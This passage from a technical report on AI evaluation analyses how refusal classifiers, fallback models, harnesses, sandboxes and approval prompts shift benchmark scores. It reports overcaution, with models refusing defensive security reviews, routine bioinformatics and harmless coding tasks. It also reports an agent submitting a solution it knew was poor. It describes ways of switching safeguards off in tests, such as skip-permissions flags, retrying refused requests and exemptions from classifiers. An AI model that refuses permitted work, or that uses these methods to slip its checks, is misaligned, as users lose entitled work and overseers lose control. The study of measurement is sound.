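It is also easy to blame refusals for failures with other causes. David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, ran open-weight models on their own machines, so no provider's classifier could interfere. Their agents had 30 small security tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of code or checking that a fix worked. Each failed run received one of 14 labels, including separate ones for refusals, tool failures and lack of capability.

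The official version of Google's Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 1 of 150 runs on security tasks. An "uncensored" version, which other developers had altered to refuse less, succeeded in 21. Visible refusals cannot explain the difference, because the logs contained none from either version. The difference was also not specific to security work, since the uncensored version passed 40% of runs on ordinary programming tasks and the official one passed none.

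In a smaller test with a strict harness, the official Gemma model failed all 50 runs because it kept listing the same files or sending badly formed tool calls. When David and Gervais used a more forgiving harness that corrected these mistakes, the tool failures disappeared, but the model still solved nothing.

Altering a model to refuse less can also damage it. A version of Llama 3.1 8B modified in this way had tool failures in 124 of 150 runs, compared with 35 for the official version, and solved no security tasks. An evaluator who saw only the scores might have concluded that refusals made no difference to Llama's performance, even though the modified model could barely operate the tools.

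The labels are less certain than the scores. Two AI reviewers read 120 of the Gemma logs without knowing which version had produced them. They agreed completely about refusals, but this is weak evidence that refusal labels are reliable because the Gemma security runs contained no refusals. Their choice of main failure label matched the original in only 37% and 47% of cases. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise in a full log, but it is much harder to decide why an agent failed when it did not refuse.

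## How blocked tasks are scored

An evaluator who knows which tasks a refusal classifier interrupted still has to decide how to score them. The evaluator can count them as failures, count a fallback model's answers instead, or leave them out. On one benchmark, these choices give Claude Fable 5.1 scores of about 11%, 23% and 42%.

### Three scores from the same runs

In a test of N tasks, the classifier intervenes on a share b, and the model passes a share u of the other (1 − b)N tasks. If a fallback model takes over on the bN tasks with an intervention, a share f of them also pass. Each score is the number of passes divided by the number of tasks counted, so N cancels out. The last column uses hypothetical values of b = 10%, u = 80% and f = 60%.

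| How blocked tasks count | Passes | Tasks counted | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | (1 − b)uN | N | (1 − b)u | 72% |
| Fallback answers count | (1 − b)uN + bfN | N | (1 − b)u + bf | 78% |
| Dropped | (1 − b)uN | (1 − b)N | u | 80% |

The first score measures what a user gets without a fallback, and the second measures what a user gets with one. The score that leaves out blocked tasks measures the model only on work the classifier lets through.

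None of these scores measures how the model would do with the classifier switched off, because the model never got to finish the blocked tasks. If it would have passed a share m of them, its score without the classifier would be (1 − b)u + bm. Since m is between 0 and 1, that score must be between (1 − b)u and (1 − b)u + b, which is 72% to 82% in the example. The width of this range is always b, so the more tasks the classifier blocks, the less precisely the benchmark measures the model's own score.

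These bounds assume that removing the classifier would not change the results on untouched tasks. This assumption is usually reasonable, but it fails if a provider weakens answers without saying so, as Anthropic did in Fable 5's first days. The evaluator would then count some affected tasks as untouched.

The value of f may also differ from the fallback model's own pass rate, because it includes runs that switched models partway.

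### Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench and SRE Bench

*Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), by the independent model-testing company Vals AI, gives enough detail to calculate all of these quantities for two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SRE Bench. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the set of command-line tasks used in Boundary-Bench. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Vals AI ran Fable 5.1 with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as fallbacks, then published a second set of scores that counts every task that used a fallback as a failure.

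| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 267 | 262 | Vals AI |
| Tasks with a fallback | 23 | 195 | Vals AI |
| Score with fallback answers | 85.02% | 22.90% | Vals AI |
| Score with blocked tasks as failures | 79.03% | 10.69% | Vals AI |
| Total passes | 227 | 60 | Arithmetic |
| Passes on untouched tasks | 211 of 244 (86.5%) | 28 of 67 (41.8%) | Arithmetic |
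| Passes on tasks with a fallback | 16 of 23 (69.6%) | 32 of 195 (16.4%) | Arithmetic |
| Bounds on the model's own score | 79.0% to 87.6% | 10.7% to 85.1% | Arithmetic |

Terminal-Bench has 267 tasks, of which 227 (85.02%) passed when fallback runs were counted and 211 (79.03%) passed without them, so the fallback runs contributed 16 passes. A fallback occurred on 23 tasks and the other 244 were unaffected. The lower bound is therefore 211 of 267, and the upper bound is 234, which counts all 23 blocked tasks as passes.

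The scoring rule changes the Terminal-Bench result by at most 7.5 points. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the 267 attempts are presumably three per task. The 23 interventions could come from about eight tasks that the classifier blocked every time or from 23 tasks that it blocked once each. A user who needs one of those tasks done could probably get past the classifier by retrying in the second case, but not in the first.

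On SRE Bench, the classifier intervened on 74% of the tasks, so the bounds on Fable 5.1's own score are too wide to be useful. They narrow to between 22.9% and 41.8% if we further assume that Fable 5.1 would do at least as well on the blocked tasks as the runs in which a weaker model took over, and no better on them than on the untouched tasks. The first assumption seems fairly safe. The second would be wrong if the classifier mostly flagged easy tasks with alarming wording. The 41.8% also has a standard error of about 6 points because it comes from only 67 tasks.

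It is also unclear why the fallback runs did so badly on SRE Bench. The older models may be much worse at this work, the handoff may have disrupted the runs, or the blocked tasks may be harder. Running Opus 5 alone on all 262 tasks would help separate these explanations. If it also did much worse on the 195 blocked tasks than on the other 67, the blocked tasks are probably harder.

Vals AI reports much smaller changes on its other benchmarks. Counting fallbacks as failures lowers Fable 5.1's score from 67.87% to 66.85% on the Vals Index, the company's combined measure. The score falls from 55.29% to 54.33% on Legal Research Bench and from 6.67% to 5.83% on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark.

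The gap between the two scores is bf, so it can be small either because the classifier rarely intervened or because the fallback model failed most of its tasks. If the fallback runs passed at the same rate as the whole test, the 0.96-point gap on Legal Research Bench would correspond to fallbacks on about 2% of tasks, and the 0.84-point gap on Harvey's benchmark to about 13%. An evaluator who publishes both scores should therefore also publish the number of interventions, as Vals AI did for Terminal-Bench and SRE Bench.

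### How evaluators scored Fable 5

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the different ways evaluators had already handled the original Fable 5. Artificial Analysis published scores that included fallback answers, Vals AI published scores under two rules, and the team behind Agents' Last Exam separated untouched tasks from rerouted ones. The ARC Prize Foundation ran no verified tests, for an unrelated reason. Anthropic required users to let it keep prompts for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to expose its private questions.

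The largest published gap is on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In Vals AI's test, Fable 5 scored 93.18% (second place) with Opus 4.8 as the fallback and 55.56% (94th place) with refusals counted as failures.

The two scores limit how many GPQA questions could have fallen back, a number missing from the article. The fallback answers contributed 37.62 points, so at least 37.6% of the questions fell back. Fable 5 answered 55.56% correctly by itself, so at most 44.4% fell back. Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) lists a GPQA score of 92.42%, which appears to be that model's own. If Opus 4.8 did equally well on the blocked questions, about 41% of the questions fell back and Fable 5 got about 94% of the others right.

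The two models are therefore close to equal on GPQA, so the 93.18% score would be about the same whichever one had answered. The 55.56% score is a poor measure of how much science Fable 5 knows, but it is a fairly accurate guide to the problems a chemist would have using the API without a fallback.

An effect this large in one field can still be tiny in a broad average. The same rule change lowered Fable 5's score on the Vals Index from 75.14% to 74.92%. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the fallbacks mainly affected Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the academic tests GPQA, MMLU Pro and MMMU. A company choosing a model for biology would learn almost nothing about its refusals from the index.

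Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. Fable 5 scored 64.9 with the fallback answers included, about 5 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If those answers earned around 60% of the available credit, counting them as failures would lower Fable 5's score by roughly 5 points and remove its lead. This estimate is rough because the index combines ten tests with different scoring methods.

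Fable 5's lead on Humanity's Last Exam looks safer. It scored 53%, more than 7 points above Opus 4.8, and fell back to Opus 4.8 on 9% of questions. If Opus 4.8 got those questions right at its usual rate of about 46%, it contributed around 4 points, and Fable 5 would still score about 49% if every fallback counted as a failure. Fable 5 would fall below Opus 4.8 only if Opus 4.8 had got at least three-quarters of the blocked questions right, which is unlikely on a test where it usually gets fewer than half.

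Artificial Analysis also names the second model beside the score. The Portuguese version of its model page, *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Claude Fable 5*, lists the tested system as "Claude Fable 5 (Max, Opus 4.8 Fallback)".

On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program without seeing its source code, b reaches 100%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* charts a fallback on every task. Counting these tasks as failures gives Fable 5 a score of zero, and dropping them leaves nothing to score. Counting the fallback answers would credit Fable 5 with roughly the score of Opus 4.8, which thezvi puts at 79% to 88%. The bounds run from 0% to 100%, so measuring Fable 5's ability at this task requires testing the same model without the classifier.

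### The figures for Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) introduces a benchmark of long professional tasks in 55 fields, developed with more than 250 industry experts. The team ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, with Opus 4.8 answering the flagged requests. DeepLearning.AI's article gives these results:

| Tasks | Fable 5 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched by Fable 5's classifiers | 22.8% | 23.8% |
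| Rerouted to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% | Not given |
| Combined | 22.0% | 24.0% |

The article also says that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, which does not fit the rest of the table. With b = 35%, the combined score should be 0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6%, or 21.0%. A combined score of 22.0% requires b to be about 15%, and rounding cannot explain the difference.

The 35% may include tasks that the evaluators did not put in the rerouted group, or the combined score may come from a different set of runs. The benchmark's current leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, covers 122 tasks and 15 pairings of model and harness, but it does not resolve the discrepancy because none of the pairings includes Fable 5. Fable 5 would rank behind GPT-5.5 with either 21% or 22%, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the ranking, but the 35% is not a reliable value for b.

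GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5's classifiers left alone and 24.0% of all tasks, so it must have passed about 24% or 25% of the rerouted ones. The rerouted tasks were therefore no harder for GPT-5.5 than the others. This makes it more likely that Fable 5 scored lower on them because of the switch to Opus 4.8, although a task can be easy for one company's model and hard for another's.

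### Why dropped tasks make comparisons unfair

Leaving out blocked tasks changes which tasks the score covers, though it seems neutral because it neither penalises the model for the classifier nor credits it with another model's work. Suppose a benchmark has 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones. Model A passes 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, while Model B does better on both, passing 95% and 40%.

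Now suppose A's classifier blocks 30 of the hard tasks and the evaluator drops them. A passes 57 of the remaining 70 tasks, or 81%. B has no blocked tasks and passes 73 of 100. A appears to be 8 points better, although B passes 61 of the same 70 tasks, or 87%. Scoring both models on those 70 tasks restores the correct order. Agents' Last Exam makes this kind of comparison for untouched tasks.

Comparing models only on tasks that both completed does not show how they would have done on the others. *Claude Fable 5 vs Opus 4.8* (Fortuin and Fernandez, 2026) compared the two models on agent tasks drawn from published "skills", which are sets of instructions for particular tools. Each task received a score out of 100 for following the instructions and reaching the goal. On the 917 tasks that both models completed, Fable 5 averaged 92.9 and Opus 4.8 averaged 92.0. These averages exclude another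 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished, including four defensive security reviews and five routine bioinformatics jobs.

The formulas also work for average scores. The test ran without a fallback. If each refusal scored zero, Fable 5 would average 90.3 over all 943 tasks. Opus 4.8 would then need an average of only 32 on the 26 blocked tasks to beat it, and it almost certainly did better than that. Classifier blocks on fewer than 3% of the tasks can therefore change which model comes first. With Opus 4.8 as a fallback, Fable 5 would probably have kept its lead, because Opus 4.8's results on those tasks would have counted towards Fable 5's score.

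Fortuin and Fernandez consider the 0.9-point lead too small to matter and recommend Opus 4.8 for most users because it costs less. They work for Tessl, which sells tools for managing skills, but the tasks are public. They ran their test before Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard on AI development, so the safeguard could have weakened some of the 917 answers without any visible sign.

Dropping tasks works especially badly when the classifier blocks most of a benchmark. In LatchBio's tests, Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of the 100 tasks in TxBench-PP, a benchmark of drug-development work, so one extra pass would move a score based on those seven by 14 points. LatchBio says the smaller samples and differences in difficulty make it hard to compare Fable 5.1's scores with Opus 5's, so it describes individual examples of better reasoning instead.

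The blocked tasks were also concentrated in certain subjects. Fable 5.1 almost always refused work on pathogens and often refused to interpret human genomes, but it never refused tasks about model organisms such as mice and zebrafish. A score based only on the tasks that weren't blocked would therefore cover a lot of mouse biology but very little virology.

Longer tasks are probably more likely to drop out as well, because the small risk of refusal at each request adds up over a run, as the risk of approval denial does. Outside the biosecurity benchmarks, most refusals came after the agent had begun its analysis, and in a typical interrupted run it had already executed four commands. LatchBio reports that Fable 5.1 refused all of its long-horizon tasks, though their subject matter may also have contributed.

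The set of tasks unaffected by refusals can change with the harness. On SpatialBench-Verified, another of LatchBio's benchmarks, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in the Pi harness and 16.8% in Claude Code. If one evaluator used Pi, another used Claude Code, and both dropped refused runs, the first would keep about half the runs and the second about five-sixths, so their scores could differ because the remaining tasks differed. Opus 5, however, refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity. Because the direction depends on the model, an evaluator cannot correct for the harness by applying the same adjustment to every model's score in Pi.

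The shared set of tasks also shrinks as more models are compared. If five models are each blocked on a different tenth of the tasks, only half remain. Different companies' classifiers overlap in what they block, so the loss should be smaller in practice, but a leaderboard of 30 models could still compare them on only the most innocuous tasks.

Counting fallback answers avoids this problem but can make comparisons between providers unfair. If an evaluator counts blocks by OpenAI's filter as failures but accepts Opus 4.8's fallback answers for Fable 5, Claude gets a second attempt that OpenAI's model does not. This is fair when comparing the services as sold, but not when comparing the capabilities of the two models.

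### How a retuned classifier moves the score

Suppose a provider keeps the same model but adopts a stricter classifier that raises b by 10 percentage points, and the newly blocked tasks are typical of the benchmark. With u = 70% and f = 43%, the score that counts blocked tasks as failures falls by 0.10 × 70%, or 7 points. The score that counts fallback answers falls by 0.10 × (70% − 43%), or 2.7 points. The score on untouched tasks stays the same. A published drop is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule the evaluator used.

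Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 soon after its launch and re-released it in July 2026. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the new version had an additional cybersecurity classifier, which flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests and sent them to Opus 4.8. Mercor, a company that builds benchmarks of professional work, had tested the first version in June, so it could compare the two. Half of its software engineering benchmark, APEX-SWE, covers building and connecting systems (Integration), and the other half covers diagnosing faults from logs and similar data (Observability). APEX-Agents covers law, banking and consulting.

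| Benchmark | Fable 5, June | Fable 5, re-release | Change | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE | 65.5% | 54.8% | −10.7 points | 45.3% |
| Observability half | 69.7% | 50.3% | −19.3 | 43.3% |
| Integration half | 61.3% | 59.3% | −2.0 | 47.3% |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 | 42.5% |

The APEX-SWE figures for Opus 4.8 come from Mercor's *Claude Opus 4.8 tops APEX-SWE, places 2nd on APEX-Agents*. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives a margin of error of 6.2 points for the June APEX-SWE score. If the second score has a similar margin, chance is unlikely to explain a 10.7-point fall.

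The Opus 4.8 scores also allow a rough estimate of how often the re-released model fell back. If Fable 5 itself had not changed, and Opus 4.8 handled each blocked task from start to finish at its usual pass rate, Opus 4.8 would have had to handle about 73% of the Observability tasks for that score to fall from 69.7% to 50.3%. For Integration, the figure is about 14%.

Vals AI later found fallbacks on 74% of the SRE Bench tasks, which probably involve similar work. Without that result, a rate of 73% would be hard to believe, but the support is weak because the tests used different versions of Fable. The true rate could also be lower if switching models partway through a run reduced performance further. But even if every blocked run had failed, the classifier would have had to intervene on at least 28% of typical Observability tasks to produce the whole drop.

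Mercor concludes from the flat APEX-Agents score that the new classifier did not affect professional-services work. This may well be true, since contracts and financial models have little to do with hacking, but the score is poor evidence for it. Opus 4.8 scores 42.5% on the same benchmark, so even if the classifier had sent it every task, Fable 5's score would have fallen by only about 1 point, well within the margin of error of about 4 points. When two models are equally good at the work, the fallback score can't be used to tell how often the classifier intervened, so Mercor would need to count the fallbacks in its logs.

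The June baseline for APEX-Agents is also uncertain. Mercor originally published a score of 45.0% for Fable 5 but later gave the original's score as 43.6%. Its figures for the original's token use and step count also changed, which suggests that it reran or reprocessed the test. The drop would be 1.7 points if measured from 45.0%, which is still too small to distinguish from chance.

Results can also improve between model versions. Ruby on Rails (2026), the web framework project, runs its own benchmark of AI models. Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a task worded like a security test report, while Fable 5.1 fixed every problem in the same report. Their overall scores were close, at 90% and 92%. Three attempts at one task are too few to establish a trend, and Anthropic changed the model itself between versions, so the improvement may not have come from the classifier.

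The same difficulty affects any comparison of fallback scores over time. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Vals AI measured 80.52% for Fable 5 in June and 85.02% for Fable 5.1 in September. Fable 5.1 may be better at the tasks, but its classifiers may also have intervened less often. The fallback changed too, since Vals AI used only Opus 4.8 in June and added the newer Opus 5 in September. Runs with a fallback accounted for 6 of the 85 points in September, more than the whole 4.5-point rise. Comparing the two models' pass rates on attempts where neither model's classifiers intervened would remove the fallback models' contribution. Vals AI's published totals are enough to calculate the September pass rate on attempts without intervention, but not to match those attempts with the ones from June.

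## Comparing product harnesses with evaluators' scaffolds

In February 2026, METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in their vendors' harnesses and again in an evaluator's scaffold, and found no significant difference in scores for either model. The products' safeguards were almost certainly switched off, so this result doesn't show that safeguards have no effect on scores.

### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

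METR measured most of its time horizons with two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Some readers distrusted the results because Anthropic and OpenAI have put so much work into making Claude Code and Codex good at software engineering. METR had already measured each model in one of its own scaffolds, so it measured each again in the vendor's product.

| Model | Harness | How the harness works |
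|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | ReAct | The model takes an action, sees the result and repeats |
| Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | A similar loop, but the model can start subagents to search code or plan |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Before each action, one subagent advises, several propose actions and several rate them; only the top-rated action runs |
| GPT-5 | Codex | A simple loop with a more sophisticated tool for editing files |

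The two products also give the model much more elaborate instructions, including to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

METR modified the inspect_swe wrappers that ran the products to tell the agent how much of its token budget was left and to retry requests that timed out. One of the 69 task families in HCAST, a set of tasks METR uses, ran without the token messages because of a scoring problem. METR then read transcripts from tasks where a product had done much worse than the scaffold. In some of them, the scoring code had rejected correct answers for containing spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs.

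METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model should succeed half the time. To compare two horizons, METR used the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing results and repeats the calculation on each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost an even split. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not significant at the usual 5% level, since Codex would have had to win fewer than about 2.5% of the samples.

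Neither result shows that the harnesses are equally good. METR concludes only that the choice of harness doesn't make a huge difference, and the comparisons could easily have missed a moderate gain or loss. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so each product was compared with the better of the two scaffolds for its model.

The token limit could have lowered the products' scores, because each model had the same budget in both of its harnesses (8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5) and a product might use its tokens faster. METR plotted how each agent would have scored with smaller budgets, counting unfinished runs as failures. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off, so METR reran that agent with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

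Some of the products' failures came from how they organise the work, not from a safeguard blocking an action. METR suspects that GPT-5 in Codex kept addressing an absent user because it did not recognise that the test was automated, and that the lack of dialogue put it outside its usual conditions. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code found at the last step of a four-step plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. On a task with limited queries, it several times used most of them on a script that did not print the results.

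### Which safeguards were switched on

The inspect_swe wrappers that METR used turn off the agents' own permission prompts and sandboxing by default, according to UK AISI's *Agent Bridge*, which describes how Inspect connects to outside agents. METR's write-up does not mention approval or sandbox settings, and its list of changes to the wrappers does not include turning these layers back on.

That documentation is newer than METR's test, so the default could have been different in February. This is unlikely, because the change log from Meridian Labs (2026), which publishes inspect_swe, records only one change to approvals or sandboxing between February and early May. That change gave Codex an approval policy of `never` and full access in ACP mode, a separate way of running it.

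METR's test therefore doesn't measure how approval prompts or the products' sandboxes affect a score. It also provides very little evidence about the effect of the providers' classifiers, because they were presumably active in both harnesses. The only product restrictions whose effects it could have captured are those in the built-in instructions and tools, and it can't separate those effects from the effects of the other differences between the harnesses.

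The result still helps in estimating how Claude Code would perform with its permission prompts on. Claude Code's other features gave Opus 4.5 no clear advantage on METR's tasks, so they probably would have done little to offset any actions denied during an unattended run in a stricter mode. METR's published horizon is therefore more likely to be too high than too low as an estimate for that kind of use.

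A wrapped product can also differ from the one a customer buys. UK AISI describes several such differences in the current version of Inspect:

- Inspect withholds web search, page fetching and code execution when they run on the provider's servers, unless the evaluator grants them. Most inspect_swe agents grant web search by default.
- Inspect ignores the product's own settings for reasoning effort, temperature and output length and uses the evaluator's.
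- Claude Code normally sends some background work to a smaller model. In Inspect, the model under test does that work unless the evaluator arranges otherwise.

GPT-5 may have received another model's instructions too. The wrapper uses a model profile to choose Codex's system prompt, and Meridian Labs' *Codex CLI* gives the default profile as `gpt-5-codex`. According to the change log, the default prompt became GPT-5.1's in December 2025. METR tested plain GPT-5, so neither default would have matched the model.

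Repeating METR's comparison today would introduce another imbalance. Since March 2026, the Claude Code wrapper has retried refused requests, up to three times by default according to Meridian Labs' *Claude Code*. Inspect's own ReAct agent stops at the first refusal unless the evaluator changes the setting. On a benchmark with many security tasks, Claude Code's score could rise because of the wrapper's retries, which are not part of the product.

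### How far scores move without a vendor's product

Even scaffolds without product safeguards can produce very different scores. Starace's GAIA study, which found the 28-point gap for Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned earlier, used three scaffolds, all built in Inspect. One was the standard ReAct loop. Another gave the same model three roles: a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. The third had the model write a plan without using tools, then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

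Five models attempted each of 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times. The next table shows the percentage-point gap between each model's best and worst scaffolds.

| Model | Easier questions, crashes excluded | Harder questions, crashes excluded | Harder questions, crashes counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
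| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

"Crashes" here means runs affected by the software defect described earlier, in which the software could not read an error code returned by Anthropic's page-fetching tool. The defect mainly affected the two planning scaffolds, probably because ReAct had a web browser instead.

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Anthropic's models fit the prediction on the easier questions but not on the harder ones, where Opus had the largest gap of all. Once the crashed runs were excluded, the planner-actor-rater scaffold clearly beat ReAct on the harder questions for all three Claude models. For Gemini and GPT-5.5, its advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

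The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them best isolates the effect of prompts and organisation. On the harder questions, Gemini scored 86.0% when it planned first and then executed, and 75.2% with the planner, actor and rater. On the easier questions, GPT-5.5's scores in the same two scaffolds differed by 0.6 points. An evaluator who measured an 11-point gap like Gemini's between a product and a scaffold could not assume that safeguards caused any of it.

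The differences can also be small. For *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Vats and Golev ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and the OpenHands SDK. On 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, each model's pass rates in any two harnesses differed by between 0 and 8 points. Only the largest of these gaps was statistically distinguishable from zero. A gap of 8 points is only four of the 50 tasks, so the study could easily have missed smaller effects.

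Token use varied far more, with one harness using up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. Each harness also had its own typical way of failing with both models. Goose failed mostly through faulty reasoning, OpenHands through problems with verification and the turn limit, and OpenCode through idle loops and timeouts. If Vats and Golev had given every harness a tight token limit, the one that used the most tokens would probably have failed many more tasks, widening the gap in pass rates.

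### When the product's features raise the score

On other benchmarks, a vendor's harness has beaten an evaluator's scaffold by a wide margin. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares models in standard scaffolds, had tested Claude models in its own CORE-Agent. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports what happened when they ran in Claude Code instead:

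| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | Almost 10 points lower | About −10 |

After this comparison, the team corrected the grading of eight tasks and removed one impossible task, which raised Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code from 78% to 95%. The table shows scores from before these changes.

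Claude Code's permission layer was off here too. The script that Carlini contributed to HAL for running Claude Code on CORE-Bench uses the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which, according to Anthropic, disables all permission prompts. The script also includes instructions for the agent to copy the answer keys exactly and not to round numbers, and it is written to resume a session up to twice if the agent has not produced a readable answer file. Some of the 36-point gain may therefore come from the script and not from Claude Code.

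The HAL team is unsure what caused the jump. It suggests that the newer Claude models may be better tuned to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, hindered a stronger one.

METR had also tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and found practically no difference from the scaffold that already suited the model best. HAL used different tasks and compared Claude Code with a scaffold designed when the top score on CORE-Bench was around 20%. A product's advantage over a scaffold can therefore be large or close to zero, depending on which scaffold the evaluator picks.

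The 36-point gain for Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench is about five times the average loss on solvable tasks under Boundary-Bench's strict policy. The benchmarks are too different for a precise comparison, but a better-suited harness can raise a score by more than fairly severe restrictions lower it.

### Why the safeguards' share cannot be separated

The score difference between a product and a scaffold, D, combines several effects:

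D = I + T + C + M + S

Here, I is the effect of the instructions, T of the tools, C of context handling, M of the model's training for a particular harness, and S of the safeguards. An evaluator who changes the whole harness measures only D. If D is zero, the safeguards may have had no effect, or they may have lowered the score by 10 points while better tools and context handling raised it by 10. Running more tasks makes the estimate of D more precise but does not separate S from the other effects.

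The effect of the fit between a model and its developer's own harness is particularly hard to remove from the comparison. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed HAL's results for 18 models, note that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code while also adjusting Claude Code to suit Claude. They say they cannot show from their data that this has happened. If it has, a model might lose points in an evaluator's scaffold because the tools are unfamiliar. That would make the product look better by comparison and hide some of the drop in score caused by its safeguards.

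Gundlach and colleagues also found that some changes of scaffold made it about 100 times cheaper to reach the same accuracy. After allowing for price and benchmark, the scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the model did. They call this a first pass. Most of the scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, so it is uncertain how much of the variation is due to the scaffold and how much to the benchmark. They also lacked the data to tell which parts of a scaffold mattered.

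Adding the effects together is a simplification, because the same safeguard can lower scores more in one harness than in another. On Starace's harder questions, ReAct made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt, while the planner-then-executor scaffold made 6.4. If both had an approval layer that wrongly denied 1% of actions, an average ReAct run would have an 80% chance of avoiding a wrongful denial, compared with 94% for the other scaffold. S therefore depends partly on how many actions the rest of the harness leads the model to take.

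### Changing one layer in one harness

Measuring S requires keeping the same harness and switching only one layer. The model, harness version, instructions, tools, task wording, container, token budget and provider access must all stay the same. Automatic updates are easy to overlook. Meridian Labs' wrapper used Claude Code 2.1.3 by default from January 31, 2026. On February 10, it went back to downloading the current stable version, so runs before and after that date could have used different versions.

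Existing software already allows most of the necessary changes:

| Layer | What the evaluator changes | What could spoil the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tool restrictions | Allow or disallow `WebSearch` in the Claude Code wrapper | The agent may reach the same pages from the command line |
| Sandbox | Set Codex to `workspace-write` or `danger-full-access`, with the approval policy at `never` both times | The sandbox may not work inside the test container |
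| Approval | Have Inspect approve every action, or apply the approval rules under test | Inspect's handling of a rejection differs from the vendor's |

OpenAI keeps these two settings separate in Codex, so evaluators can test the sandbox on its own. The flag that turns both off is unsuitable for this test because comparing a run that uses it with a run under Codex's normal settings would measure the combined effect of both layers.

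For the approval test, Inspect can review a product's tool calls while the product's own approval prompts are off. UK AISI says that Inspect checks each call before the product receives it. If Inspect rejects a call, it gives the model an explanation, the model responds again, and the product receives only the replacement. Evaluators can therefore apply identical approval rules to Claude Code and Codex. This measures the effect of those rules, not of either vendor's permission mode, so testing Claude Code's auto mode still requires running auto mode.

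Approving every action in the comparison runs is better than turning the approval system off, because the system has side effects. For example, Inspect blocks connections to remote tool servers while an approval policy is active. If the policy were active in only one set of runs, the agents would differ in their tools as well as their permissions. Inspect also cannot review web searches that run on the provider's servers, so those searches must be available in both sets of runs or in neither.

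Each task needs several runs under both settings. Suppose a layer lowers the pass rate from 50% to 45%. If all the runs were independent, an evaluator would need about 1,560 per setting for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level. Running the same tasks under both settings and comparing results task by task reduces that number, because many tasks have the same outcome every time. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If a benchmark had that pattern, and the agent passed the mixed tasks half the time, the evaluator would need roughly 520 runs per setting, or about six runs of each task on a benchmark the size of Terminal-Bench.

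The logs should also record every intervention by the permission layer. If the pass rate falls by 5 points but the layer acted in only 1% of runs, its blocks cannot explain most of the drop. The drop may instead be due mostly to chance or to something else the evaluator changed by accident.

A result from one bundle may not carry over to another. When Boundary-Bench came close to this design by changing its own security policy and keeping the harness fixed, Grok 4.5 lost almost twice as many points in Codex as in Grok Build. Layers can also affect each other. In Codex, a sandbox should lower scores more when nobody can approve an exception, so an evaluator measuring its effect for supervised users would have to repeat the sandbox test with approvals set to `on-request` and a script that answers the requests.

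## Testing with the safeguards removed

An evaluator can switch off a product's sandbox and approval prompts but needs the developer's help to remove a commercial model's classifiers or trained refusals. Developers give that help mainly for tests of dangerous capabilities, where a blocked request could make a model look safer than it is.

### Three ways to remove safeguards

A helpful-only model is a version that the developer has trained or adjusted so that it hardly ever refuses. Using one is among three common ways to test with fewer safeguards, and each leaves different layers in place.

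| Method | What it removes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from classifiers, same weights | The refusal classifiers named in the exemption, and the fallbacks they trigger | Trained refusals, any other classifiers, and the harness's permission mode and sandbox |
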